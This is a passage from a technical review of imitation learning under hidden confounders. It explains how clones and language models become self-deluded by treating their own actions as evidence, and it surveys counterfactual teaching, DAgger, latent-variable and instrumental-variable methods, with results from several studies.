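Even a perfect clone is a problem when someone needs it to pursue a particular goal. Suppose that half of a delivery firm's recorded trips go to the harbour and half to the airport. The clone drives sensibly to one or the other, but a parcel needed at the airport gets there only half the time. More recordings won't change that, and each turn the clone makes towards the harbour makes it more likely to continue there. The clone also copies unwanted goals, so if one recorded trip in a hundred is a driver's private errand, one in a hundred of the clone's trips will be too.

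This narrows Ortega's claim that imitation cannot work from data alone. For the part of θ that is pure preference, data alone can be enough to reproduce the experts' behaviour as a whole, and the learner lacks only a way to select the purpose. The claim is stronger for the part of θ that affects how the world responds. Vuorio and colleagues study only hidden variables that affect both the expert's actions and the world's responses.

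In practice the two parts of θ are mixed. A driver might go fast because they started late or because the forecast was dry. After a minute of driving fast, a clone can reasonably carry on as if it were late, but it has learned nothing about ice. To update correctly, it has to treat its speed as evidence about lateness but not about ice, and the recordings show only the speed.

### Language models that read their own output

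A language model learns by predicting the next token, which can be a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. It then writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting the next, so its own output becomes part of the history it reads. Here θ is whatever the writers knew or meant but did not write down.

Ortega and colleagues consider an exchange in which the user supplies the words x₁ and x₃, and the model supplies x₂. To predict a fourth word, a model that treats the whole text as human writing weights each θ by

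P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The correct weight leaves out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because the model generated x₂ without access to θ. The user's reply x₃ is still evidence about θ, and it should be interpreted as a reply to x₂.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose it had 50 equally plausible names, and that people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. If the model reads its own guess as if a person had written it, its probability that Maxwell is the author rises from 2% to 95%, and it may go on to describe Maxwell's other work. Ortega and colleagues add that if such text ends up in a later model's training data, it will confirm the mistake.

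However, much of what a text leaves unstated is the writer's preferences. A model that has begun a detective story in French should keep treating its own sentences as evidence of which language and genre to use. This keeps a long answer coherent, but it also makes the model build on facts it has invented.

Several experiments since then have measured how models react to their own words. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then to choose again. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in some trials and "xx" instead in others. Because the prompt added no other new information, the model's confidence should have been the same either way. Its average confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was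 hidden, but 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. In the visible trials, the model never changed its answer.

That looks like self-delusion, but of two further results, only one fits that explanation well. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one, and the model switched away from the displayed answer about three quarters of the time. This fits the theory because the question alone determines the answer. However, the boost disappeared when they presented the first answer as another model's, whereas a model that took any written answer as evidence should show the boost in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. A model could have learned this from people, who tend to stand by what they have said, and the boost would then be closer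 to the preference case than to a false belief about latitudes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a new total as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Models were still less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. This was also true of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct.

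The earlier mistakes do not change the list, so the task has no fact about the world for a model to be deluded about. In human writing, though, a page of wrong sums suggests a careless writer, whose next sum is likely to be wrong too. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". If that is right, carelessness corresponds to θ, and the models continue as the same careless writer would, although the user needed correct answers.

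Schmied and colleagues found a cruder version of this mistake in a bandit game with ten buttons. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters picked it 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The version with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time. Increasing model size helped here but not in the running-total task, so it is not a reliable fix.

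The effect also appears in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) regenerated replies in real chats with parts of the history removed. In one chat, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for a different method. A model that could see its earlier code carried over a setting that caused a bug in the new code. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave equal or better answers. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, while removing the whole history lowered it a lot. This is roughly what the theory predicts if the user's words carry most of the information about what the user wants. But shorter histories also contain fewer distractions, and the comparison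 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Training on the results of its own actions

Douglas and colleagues tested a way to remove the error. In their game, a padlock opened when all 15 of its switches were in the right position. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and the other five were random. The expert knew the whole code and always opened the lock within 15 moves. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the expert's games. It could learn the ten fixed positions but had no information about the other five. Because the expert never flipped a switch wrongly, the network also learned that the lock opens after the last flip, and it predicted this after its own guesses too.

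They then let the network play, labelled each game by whether the lock had really opened, and trained the network further on those games. To measure the delusion, they compared the network's predicted probability that the lock would open with the true probability. The score, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree. It fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Being certain of something that has a one-in-four chance of happening scores 1.3863.

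The network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The network learned from further training that its guesses might fail, but the training gave it no information about the code. The expert's games were still useful, because a network trained only on random play opened the lock in just 0.05% of games.

The method works because the learner's guesses are independent of θ. In the new data, θ has its usual distribution whichever action a the learner takes, so a model that fits the data learns P(o | do(a)) instead of P(o | a). The learner doesn't need to be told θ, but it has to act, observe the results and meet a newly drawn θ each time. An expert who corrects the learner during its own runs can also prevent the error. Neither method is possible offline, where any remedy has to recover θ, or a substitute for it, from the recordings.

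Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in models that imitate only successful runs. In one game, players choose a heart or a diamond three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winning games begin with a heart. A model that imitates the winning games will therefore usually choose a heart first, although after a diamond it would have chosen the two more diamonds needed to win. It makes this mistake because it treats its own first choice as evidence that a random player will make the rest.

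Further training a model on its own games should also correct this. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, two rounds of this training raised the average score of a model moving first from 0.71 to 0.83. The measured error fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the theory, since it guarantees only that the error vanishes after unlimited retraining.

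Douglas and colleagues tested small networks on artificial games and left full-scale language models to later work. They suggested that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, might already be reducing the error in chat assistants. The later experiments partly support this. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. These models also no longer had access to their earlier reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the rewards from its own play, the rate at which it chose the most frequent button after up to ten repetitions fell from 70% to 35%. It still favoured that button after many more repetitions.

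## What a present teacher supplies and a recording lacks

Douglas and colleagues' network had to unlearn its false certainty through practice. An expert who is present while the learner acts can prevent the error from the start. Ortega and colleagues describe a way of training with such an expert, which they call *counterfactual teaching* because the expert says what they would have done but doesn't act.

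### A lesson, step by step

Each training run starts with a newly drawn θ, which the expert can see and the learner cannot. The learner has a memory of the run so far. At every step:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each action the expert might choose next.
2. It picks its own action at random according to those probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert, who has seen the same history, names the action they would have chosen.
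4. The learner receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action.
5. The environment responds to the learner's action. That action and the response enter the history, but the expert's answer does not.

The penalty depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, not on the action the learner took. If the learner gave box 1 a probability of 0.7 and the expert would have opened box 1, the penalty is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, even if the learner opened box 2.

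Training adjusts a network using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the network's internal settings would change the penalty. In counterfactual teaching, the gradient calculation has to treat the action the learner picked as fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the later penalties by pushing the learner towards actions that make the expert easy to predict afterwards, whether or not the expert would take them.

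The learner can also practise predicting the environment's response, with the actual response as the correct answer. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching. They think the penalty on actions might be enough without factual teaching when the policy is all that matters.

### Why the lesson prevents self-delusion

In 1,000 training runs of the game with the prize and the frog, the learner opens box 1 about 500 times. Because it picks without knowing θ, it finds the prize in only about 250 of those runs, and a learner that fits this data expects, correctly, a prize half the time. In 500 recordings of an expert opening box 1, the prize would be there every time. If the rules allow a second try, the learner also finds out that when it gets a frog in box 1, the expert always names box 2. Recordings can't show this, because the expert never finds a frog.

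The general argument concerns which values of θ lie behind a given history. In a training run, the joint probability of θ and the history is

P(θ) × Π π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Π P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ),

where π is the learner's policy and hᵢ is the history before step i. The learner cannot see θ, so π(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the same for every θ and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. That leaves only the prior P(θ) and the evidence from the observations. In a recording, the expert's policy P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) takes the place of π, and it doesn't cancel.

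The learner minimises its average penalty by predicting how often the expert would give each answer after a particular history. Those answers come from the correct mixture of θ values, so the learner ends up with

P(a | do(earlier actions), observations),

the policy that treats its own past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove this for any learner flexible enough to represent that policy. The learner doesn't need a causal diagram or a concept of θ. The causal information comes from whoever arranged the lessons so that the expert saw θ and the learner did not.

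The lessons have to cover every role an item in the history can play. In a conversation, for instance, a model has to train on each word both as the user's and as its own. For a sequence of three items with two possible values each, having two roles raises the number of histories to learn from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64.

### DAgger: a similar procedure with a different purpose

Ross and colleagues had already developed a similar procedure, DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with an ordinary clone, which then drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The procedure adds these answers to the original recordings, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. The expert can also take over part of the time in the early rounds, so that less effort is wasted on situations that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger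 on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both.

DAgger is meant to correct compounding error by showing the learner what to do once it has drifted towards the edge of the road. It reaches the uεT guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where ε is the error of the best single policy available to the learner, measured across all the rounds. If the right speed depends on a forecast and the learner sees only the current image, no policy available to it has a small error, so the guarantee is weak. DAgger therefore needs a learner with memory to handle a hidden θ.

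When the learner has a memory, DAgger and counterfactual teaching are nearly the same. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to forward training, a forerunner of DAgger. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step of the task, in order, using the situations that the earlier policies lead to. DAgger differs because the expert chooses the actions in its first round. The expert's actions in that round are evidence about θ, so the round teaches the learner the deluded reading, although its share of the data shrinks with every further round.

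But DAgger needs a teacher for a different reason than a learner facing a hidden θ does. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. When θ is hidden and affects how the world responds, a perfect clone is exactly the deluded policy, so the learner needs the teacher however flexible the model and however large the dataset.

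### Why a recording cannot take the teacher's place

Suppose the learner gets the same lessons from recordings. It can still predict the expert's first action and receive a penalty based on what the recorded expert did. But then it picks its own action. If it opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the rest of the recording shows a different run from the learner's.

Switching to another recording, in which the expert did open box 1, changes θ to match the learner's choice, since that expert opened box 1 because the prize was in it. A learner trained on runs spliced together this way finds a prize every time and ends up with the same delusion as before.

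A larger dataset makes no difference. In the five-arm bandit, arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the recordings that begin with arm 3, but in only 20% of the games in which a learner pulls it blindly. More recordings would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. This is true even if the learner can always find a recording that matches its own choices so far. A very large dataset would make that possible, because the expert errs often enough to produce every possible sequence of pulls and payouts.

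If each recording came with a label for θ, the learner could limit its switches to recordings with the same label, and the splice would do no harm. Ortega and colleagues conclude that without labels, the learner has to devise its own causal model, including the hidden confounders that would explain the recordings. They suggest starting from a set of hypotheses about θ but say it is unclear how to build such a set into this kind of training. Ortega makes the same claim in a later note, where he asks for a supplied explanation.

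The argument applies only to the part of θ that affects how the world responds. If θ is just the expert's favourite arm, each arm's reward rate is the same in every recording, so a spliced run is as realistic as a recorded one.

### What happens when θ gradually becomes apparent

Once the teacher has gone, even a learner that had one can act only on what it can work out about θ. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. At first it has no reason to stop, but if the cars around it all slow down, it can infer that it should too.

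Swamy and colleagues' theorem is about problems like this, in which θ stays fixed for a whole run and keeps affecting what the learner sees. They compare the expert's and the learner's average reward per step as runs become very long:

- If the learner can question the expert during its own runs, the gap is at most H times its eventual error, where H limits the cost of recovering from one mistake.
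- If it can act but has nobody to question, the gap is at most the eventual difference between its runs and the expert's, measured by a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one.
- If it is offline, the gap is at most the sum of its errors over all steps.

A learner that cannot observe θ will inevitably make mistakes early in a run. If it trains by acting, those mistakes become a negligible share of the run as it gets longer, so they don't affect the limit, but they count in full in the offline limit.

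Swamy and colleagues show that offline learners can do this badly, using the example of a learner on a cliff path. It steps off the path at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing afterwards. Its error rate shrinks towards zero, but its chance of still being on the path after t steps is ½ × ⅔ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). That is 1% after 99 steps, so over a long run it loses almost all the reward. (The published proof overstates the loss by adding up the chances of falling as if the learner could fall more than once, but the learner does fail.) The example has no hidden θ, so it demonstrates compounding error, not self-delusion. Because nobody can climb back up, H is as large as the run, so the guarantee for a learner with a teacher doesn't help here either.

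Their bandit experiment tests the delusion more directly. Each pull gives a plus for the right arm and a minus for any other, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. They ran 100 games of 2,000 pulls for each of many combinations of unreliable feedback and unreliable experts. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so contained no information. The deluded learner matched the expert at some settings and failed completely at nearby ones. When the feedback was wrong 30% of the time and the expert 20% of the time, the deluded learner kept pulling whichever arm it had tried first. After 2,000 pulls it was right only one time in five. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition *latching*.

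The change is abrupt because small differences multiply. Once the deluded learner is almost sure of a wrong arm, each pull multiplies its odds for that arm over the right one by a constant factor on average. If the expert errs 20% of the time, this factor is about 0.84 when the feedback is wrong 5% of the time and about 1.21 when it is wrong 7% of the time. Over 2,000 pulls, the learner either escapes from the wrong arm or gets stuck on it for good. Both learners already knew all the probabilities, so the experiment compares two ways of updating a belief, not two ways of training.

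### When giving a clone more history makes it worse

Swamy and colleagues trained networks on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot had to run at a target speed, which changed from run to run and was known to the expert. The HalfCheetah learner could see only whether it was above or below the target, and the Ant learner didn't find out the target until step 200. Behavioural clones that saw the last five steps did worse than clones that saw only the current one. DAgger showed no such sharp decline when given the history, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions on its own runs better with history than without it.

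The theory of self-delusion predicts this, but the clones may just have learned to repeat the previous action, a shortcut they could learn even without a hidden θ. Swamy notes that a car that has learned to do this may start a turn and then drive in circles.

Two experiments from 2026 show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on a simulated robot arm, using a program that generated new demonstrations throughout training so the data never ran out. Clones that also saw the previous 24 states fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. The demonstrating program had something like a hidden intention, a random plan that was not part of the recorded state. But the plan did not affect how the objects responded, so an exact clone with the full history should have been safe. Park and Levine suggest that the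 clones either copied previous actions or met too many unfamiliar histories, but they leave the question open.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested real robot arms on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Clones with a history succeeded 12.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% for clones without one. One clone with a history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty. Sobol Mark and colleagues blame these failures on a shortage of recorded histories that resemble the ones a robot produces on its own. Their method, which gives the policy only a few key moments from the past, succeeded 53.6% of the time. On a mug-swapping task, the ordinary clone caught up with this method once it had enough demonstrations.

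More recordings would not have cured self-delusion, so the mug-swapping clone probably had a different problem. Unlimited data did not help Park and Levine's clones even though θ was only a plan, so a failure that persists with more data is not necessarily self-delusion. The control results are therefore weaker evidence for self-delusion than the bandit result, where the cause is known.

### Learning by acting, with nobody to ask

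A learner can match the expert by acting, even though it is never told what the expert would have done, because it can compare its own runs with the recordings. Training searches for any measurable difference between the two and changes the policy to reduce it.

A useful measurement in the bandit is how often a player pulls the arm with the best record of feedback so far. Late in a long game, an expert who errs 20% of the time does this on about 80% of pulls. A learner stuck on a wrong arm does this far less often, because its occasional pulls of the right arm give that arm a better record. The learner can close this gap by following the feedback, without being told θ. Swamy and colleagues' proof that this works assumes that the learner sometimes pulls an arm it didn't intend to, so every arm gets a record.

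An offline learner cannot make this comparison because it has no runs of its own. It can check its predictions only on the expert's runs, where the deluded policy looks excellent.

### Missing answers and missing consequences

A recording doesn't show what the expert would do in situations that only the learner's mistakes lead to, which results in compounding error. It also doesn't show the consequences of the learner's own actions, and this causes self-delusion.

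More answers from the expert can remove the delusion only if they are about runs in which the learner chose the actions. Suppose the expert instead went back through the recordings and said, at every moment, how likely they had been to choose each action. The expert would know the θ behind each recording when answering, so the learner would only get a better estimate of P(a | h), which is the deluded policy. Consequences remove the delusion even without the expert's answers, but they may not make the learner much better at the task, as in the padlock game.

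Some language models now train with a teacher of this kind. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a text, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which only the teacher receives extra information. This is close to counterfactual teaching, with the extra information as θ, except that the teacher gives a probability for every possible token instead of a single answer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares this with training the student on texts that the teacher wrote with the information in view, which is closer to learning from recordings. However, its method also trains the teacher to stay close to what the student would write, which should limit how much the texts depend on that information.

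If adding a teacher helps, that does not prove θ was hidden. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that DAgger and on-policy distillation often beat cloning in practice even when the learner can represent the expert's policy, and proposes noise in the expert's behaviour as the reason. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds that querying the expert can help a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy, even in a one-step task, where errors can't compound and the learner has no earlier action to misread.

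Swamy and colleagues call acting in the environment "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. It is sufficient only under their conditions, including that θ eventually becomes apparent from the history. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because even the deluded learner matched the expert in parts of their bandit experiment. Their offline learner also treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them, so the results don't rule out that a learner could avoid both problems by first reconstructing θ from the recordings and then treating its own actions as interventions.

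## Recovering the hidden intention from the recordings

A recording shows what an expert chose and how the world responded. If a learner could sort its recordings by the θ behind them, it could study separately how experts act under each θ and how the world responds. In a new situation, it could then work out which θ it faces from the world's responses alone.

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain data although the data do not include it. In latent-variable imitation this quantity is ψ, the supplied explanation, and the model gives each recording the probability

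P(recording) = Σ P(ψ) × Π π(a | s, ψ) × P(s′ | s, a, ψ).

The sum runs over the possible values of ψ, the product runs over the steps of the recording, and s′ is the situation that comes next. The factor π accounts for the expert's choices and the last factor for their consequences, so a single ψ has to do both of the jobs that Ortega's 2024 note gives it. The method has four stages:

1. Fit the model by adjusting its factors until the recordings are as probable as possible.
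2. Infer ψ for each recording. The expert knew θ, so actions and outcomes both count as evidence.
3. Train a policy π(a | s, ψ) by cloning, with ψ as an extra input.
4. When acting, start from P(ψ) and update it only from outcomes, so that the belief in each ψ is proportional to P(ψ) × Π P(s′ | s, a, ψ).

The formula in the last stage leaves out π because the learner's own actions are interventions. The method works only if the fitted model is accurate for consequences as well as choices. A good fit to the recordings does not guarantee this.

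### A case where recordings are enough

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone are enough to recover the hidden intention, θ, under three conditions: there are infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long; θ stays fixed within each recording; and the expert takes every action in every situation infinitely often within each recording, a condition called recurrence. They also assume that what happens next depends only on the current situation, the action and θ.

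The construction behind the proof needs no neural network and no list of possible θs, only counting. For recording number i, the learner works out

p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a) = how often s′ followed when the expert took action a in situation s,  
π̂ᵢ(a | s) = how often the expert took action a in situation s.

Because the recording is endless and θ never changes in it, these frequencies equal the true probabilities for that recording's θ. The learner then starts acting and gives each recording a weight, which is the probability that the recording's counts assign to the responses the learner has received so far:

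weight of i = Π p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

The learner picks its next action by averaging the experts' estimated policies π̂ᵢ(a | s) with these weights. In the limit, this average equals the policy obtained by treating the learner's own past actions as interventions.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 very long recordings of the five-armed bandit, 200 for each best arm. It pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Pulls of arm 3 go unpaid with frequency 0.25 in the 200 recordings where it is the best arm, and 0.75 in the other 800. The two groups' relative weights are now 200 × 0.25 = 50 and 800 × 0.75 = 600, so the first group's share falls from 20% to about 8%. The learner pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1, or about 14%. Both the 8% and the 14% are correct for this game, and the learner reached them using only the number of a recording as ψ, without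 being told that a best arm exists.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

**Recordings are short.** In a recording of 20 pulls, the expert tries each inferior arm about twice. If both pulls of one arm happen to pay, counting gives that arm an estimated payout rate of 100%. If the learner later pulls that arm and gets nothing, the recording's weight drops to zero permanently, even if the recording came from the right kind of game.

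**θ changes partway through.** Suppose arm 1 is best in the first half of a recording and arm 2 in the second. In the counts for the whole recording, the expert appears to pull each of these arms 35% of the time, and both appear to pay on 68% of pulls, which matches no game in the collection. Vuorio and colleagues give the more realistic example of a drive in which a hidden factor affects only a short stretch of road.

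**The expert never takes a certain action.** This is the most serious case. On the icy road, for example, no recorded driver goes fast, so the frequency of skids at high speed is zero divided by zero, and the theorem does not apply however many recordings there are. The theorem also excludes events that cannot be undone, such as a crash, because the situations before them never recur.

Recurrence allows actions to be very rare, but the recording then has to be much longer. It takes about 100 pulls to estimate an arm's payout rate to within a few percentage points. If the expert pulls each inferior arm 10% of the time, a recording of about 1,000 turns is enough. If the expert instead pulls the best arm 99% of the time, each of the others comes up once in 400 turns, and the recording has to be 40,000 turns long. Consistent experts cause the worst self-delusion and also require the longest recordings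 to correct it.

When θ is only a preference, the theorem still holds but its policy is undesirable, because outcomes carry no information about a favourite arm and the weights stay equal. With an explicit ψ, the learner can easily avoid this by drawing one value at the start and keeping it, so that it behaves like one of the experts throughout. A delivery firm could also set ψ by hand, once it had found out which values lead to the harbour and which to the airport.

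### From the theorem to a working method

Weighing every recording at every step is impractical, so Vuorio and colleagues replace the counts with neural networks that generalize across recordings. One network, the encoder, takes a run as input and outputs a belief about ψ. Another predicts the next situation given ψ, and the policy picks an action given ψ.

Vuorio and colleagues describe a version that needs only recordings. An encoder trained on expert recordings learns to treat the actions as evidence about ψ, and would keep doing so when the learner acts. To avoid this, the method uses the prediction network as a simulator. It draws a value of ψ, generates an artificial run in which the actions do not depend on ψ, and trains a second encoder on such runs, so that the second encoder can learn only from outcomes. They warn that this version faces a harder learning problem in practice. The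 simulator also has to predict the results of actions that experts may never have taken, and on the icy road it would have no data on which to base those predictions.

In their main experiments, the learner explores the real environment instead. It acts with its current policy while θ is newly drawn for each run, and the encoder trains on what happens. At each step, training tries to increase

log P(s′ | s, a, ψ) − β × KL(new belief ‖ previous belief).

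The first term is larger when ψ helps predict the next situation. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with an adjustable weight β, discourages changes of belief that the latest outcome does not justify. The learner explores without knowing θ, so the encoder cannot infer θ from the learner's actions. The trained encoder then assigns a ψ to each expert recording, and the policy learns by ordinary cloning with that ψ as an input.

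No expert has to answer questions, but the learner has to act, so the method is not offline. On the bandit, the learner came to match the correct policy closely, both on the expert's games and on its own, although it needed more training than plain cloning. On the three control tasks (the lunar lander and two simulated robots), it clearly beat plain cloning, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. Vuorio and colleagues think DAgger had a special advantage with one of the robots, which has to reach an unknown destination and may set off in the wrong direction, because the expert can demonstrate how to recover.

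They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the learner practises while a second network is trained to tell its runs from the expert's. It beat plain cloning only on the lunar lander, where it still did worse than the new method, although Swamy and colleagues' theory suggests that this kind of training should work. It failed on the bandit because a learner can always get the best possible score from the second network by making the same choice every time, whereas the expert pulls the best arm only 60% of the time.

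The experiments had an unlimited supply of demonstrations, so they do not show how many recordings the method needs. Vuorio and colleagues did not try to keep that number low, and their method does not address compounding error.

### Hidden causes that change during a recording

Later work drops the assumption that θ stays fixed. Shao and colleagues allow it to change at every step and still use only recordings. In exchange, they assume something about the disturbances that the expert cannot see. In their airline example, the recorded price is

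a = π_E(s, θ) + noise,

where π_E is the expert's rule and the noise comes from operating costs. If costs stay high for a week, they raise a whole week of prices. A clone would learn that a high price yesterday calls for a high price today, although the experts follow no such rule.

The remedy is to assume that each disturbance dies out within k steps. Anything that happened at least k steps ago then has no connection with today's noise, so averaging over many cases with the same older history cancels the noise out. The policy has to satisfy

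E[a − π(h) | history up to k steps ago] = 0,

where h is the full history. Economists call the older history an *instrumental variable*: it helps to predict the current situation but has no link to the disturbance. The method first trains a model to generate recent events from older ones, then fits a policy to what that model generates. The larger k is, the less the older history reveals about the present, and the harder it is to determine the policy. In simulations that included robot control tasks, the method did better than earlier causal methods.

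However, it solves a different problem from Vuorio and colleagues' method. Its target policy averages the expert's choices over the values of θ that are likely given the history, which includes past actions. In the recordings, those actions are good evidence about θ. If the learner treats its own earlier prices as the same kind of evidence, it can still wrongly infer that the holiday season has begun, so removing the noise does not by itself prevent self-delusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) works in the same setting, with hidden variables that the expert knows only in part and that change during a run.

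*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the recordings contain noisy measurements of the hidden variable, and uses these as *proxies* to recover the expert's rule without exploration or an instrumental variable. For the icy road, a proxy might be a thermometer that is often a few degrees off. The method is fully offline, but it cannot work if the recordings contain no information about θ.

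### Learning goals from video and from changing plans

Two earlier methods concentrate on what people want rather than what they know. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, trained on observations with no record of actions or rewards. Their model estimates an *intention-conditioned value function*,

V(s, s⁺, z) = the expected number of future visits to outcome s⁺, starting from s and acting with intention z,

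with later visits counting for less. In a video of someone in a kitchen, s could be standing by the door, z the aim of making tea, and s⁺ a moment at which the kettle is on. The function gives the chance of seeing the kettle on along the way.

The method takes two successive frames from a video, picks another frame from the collection as a possible goal, and checks whether its current estimates place the second frame closer to that goal than the first. If so, it treats the step as one that somebody pursuing the goal would take, and gives it more weight in training. It does not try to discover what the person in the video was really doing. Each step can in this way provide information about many goals.

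In one test, Ghosh and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a maze, first on a million frames without actions or rewards, then on 250,000 steps with both. In a medium-sized maze, the final success rate was 66%, compared with 45% without the first stage and 75% for a learner that received actions and rewards for all the data. In a large maze, the rates were 32%, 18% and 42%. They also used about 90 minutes of YouTube footage for each of four Atari games, including one clip filmed by pointing a phone at a screen. On three of the games, pre-training on this footage gave the best results of the methods they compared.

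The recordings therefore made later learning more efficient, but the learner still needed labelled experience to get a policy. The method also evaluates a step by where it led, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge makes it too optimistic when outcomes are partly random. A hidden θ would cause a similar problem. Fast cars in the recordings never skid, so driving fast would look like a good step towards any destination.

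*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) handles intentions that change during a task. For example, a person clearing a table might go for the red block, then the green one. IDIL learns a policy that depends on the current intention and a rule for how one intention gives way to the next. Starting from a rough guess at both, it repeatedly finds the most likely sequence of intentions behind each demonstration, then adjusts the policy and the rule to fit. The adjustment uses up to 6 million steps of interaction with the environment, so this method is not offline either.

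Seo and Unhelkar tested IDIL on a task with several landmarks that an expert could visit in any order. With three landmarks, the expert scored 22.3 on average, IDIL 20.6 and plain cloning −7.1. Cloning failed because experts at the same spot often head in opposite directions. With five landmarks, IDIL fell further behind, scoring 27.9 against the expert's 40.1. The IDIL and cloning scores are the best each method reached during training, so they overstate both methods' performance relative to the expert's.

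A method could score well without inferring the right intentions. In a box-moving task with 44 training demonstrations from people, a method with no concept of intention did as well as IDIL, and both performed about as well as the people. To test whether IDIL could identify people's intentions, the researchers gave it the true intentions for a fifth of the demonstrations. It then identified the right intention at 60% of moments in the test demonstrations, compared with about 20% for guessing. Seo and Unhelkar note that different combinations of policy and intentions can produce exactly the same visible behaviour, so the demonstrations alone are not enough to determine the true combination. Users of IDIL must also specify the number of intentions in advance.

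### Short programs as explanations

In each of these methods, the designer chooses the form an explanation can take: one label per recording, a frame of video or an item on a fixed list. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, studies an idealised learner without that restriction. The learner considers every computer program that could generate the whole interaction, including what people do and how the world responds. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. This preference for short programs replaces the designer's judgement about which explanations are plausible. The approach extends Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s, to learners that act.

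The learner updates the weights only from what the world produces, including demonstrations. It chooses actions by Thompson sampling, as the bandit learner did, but samples a program instead of a best arm.

That is still not enough to learn from demonstrations. Suppose two programs, A and B, predict the world's responses equally well. A continues a pattern correctly whoever's turn it is, while B does so only when others act and does something senseless when the learner has to act. No demonstration favours either program, and the learner's own senseless actions are not evidence against B. If B is three bits longer, the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of A and stay there. With only these two programs, the learner would follow B one time in nine indefinitely.

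Ortega's solution is a form of turn-taking, illustrated in a version for general readers by someone learning to cook from a chef. Sometimes the chef shows the next step and sometimes the chef waits for the learner to do it, and the learner can't tell beforehand which will happen. In the mathematical model, a coin toss decides whether the learner has to act, with probability ρ, or the world supplies the step. The learner must predict the next step before it knows the result of the toss, so Program B has no signal for when to misbehave. If it plans something senseless, the chef will often take the turn and do something else, which counts as evidence against Program B.

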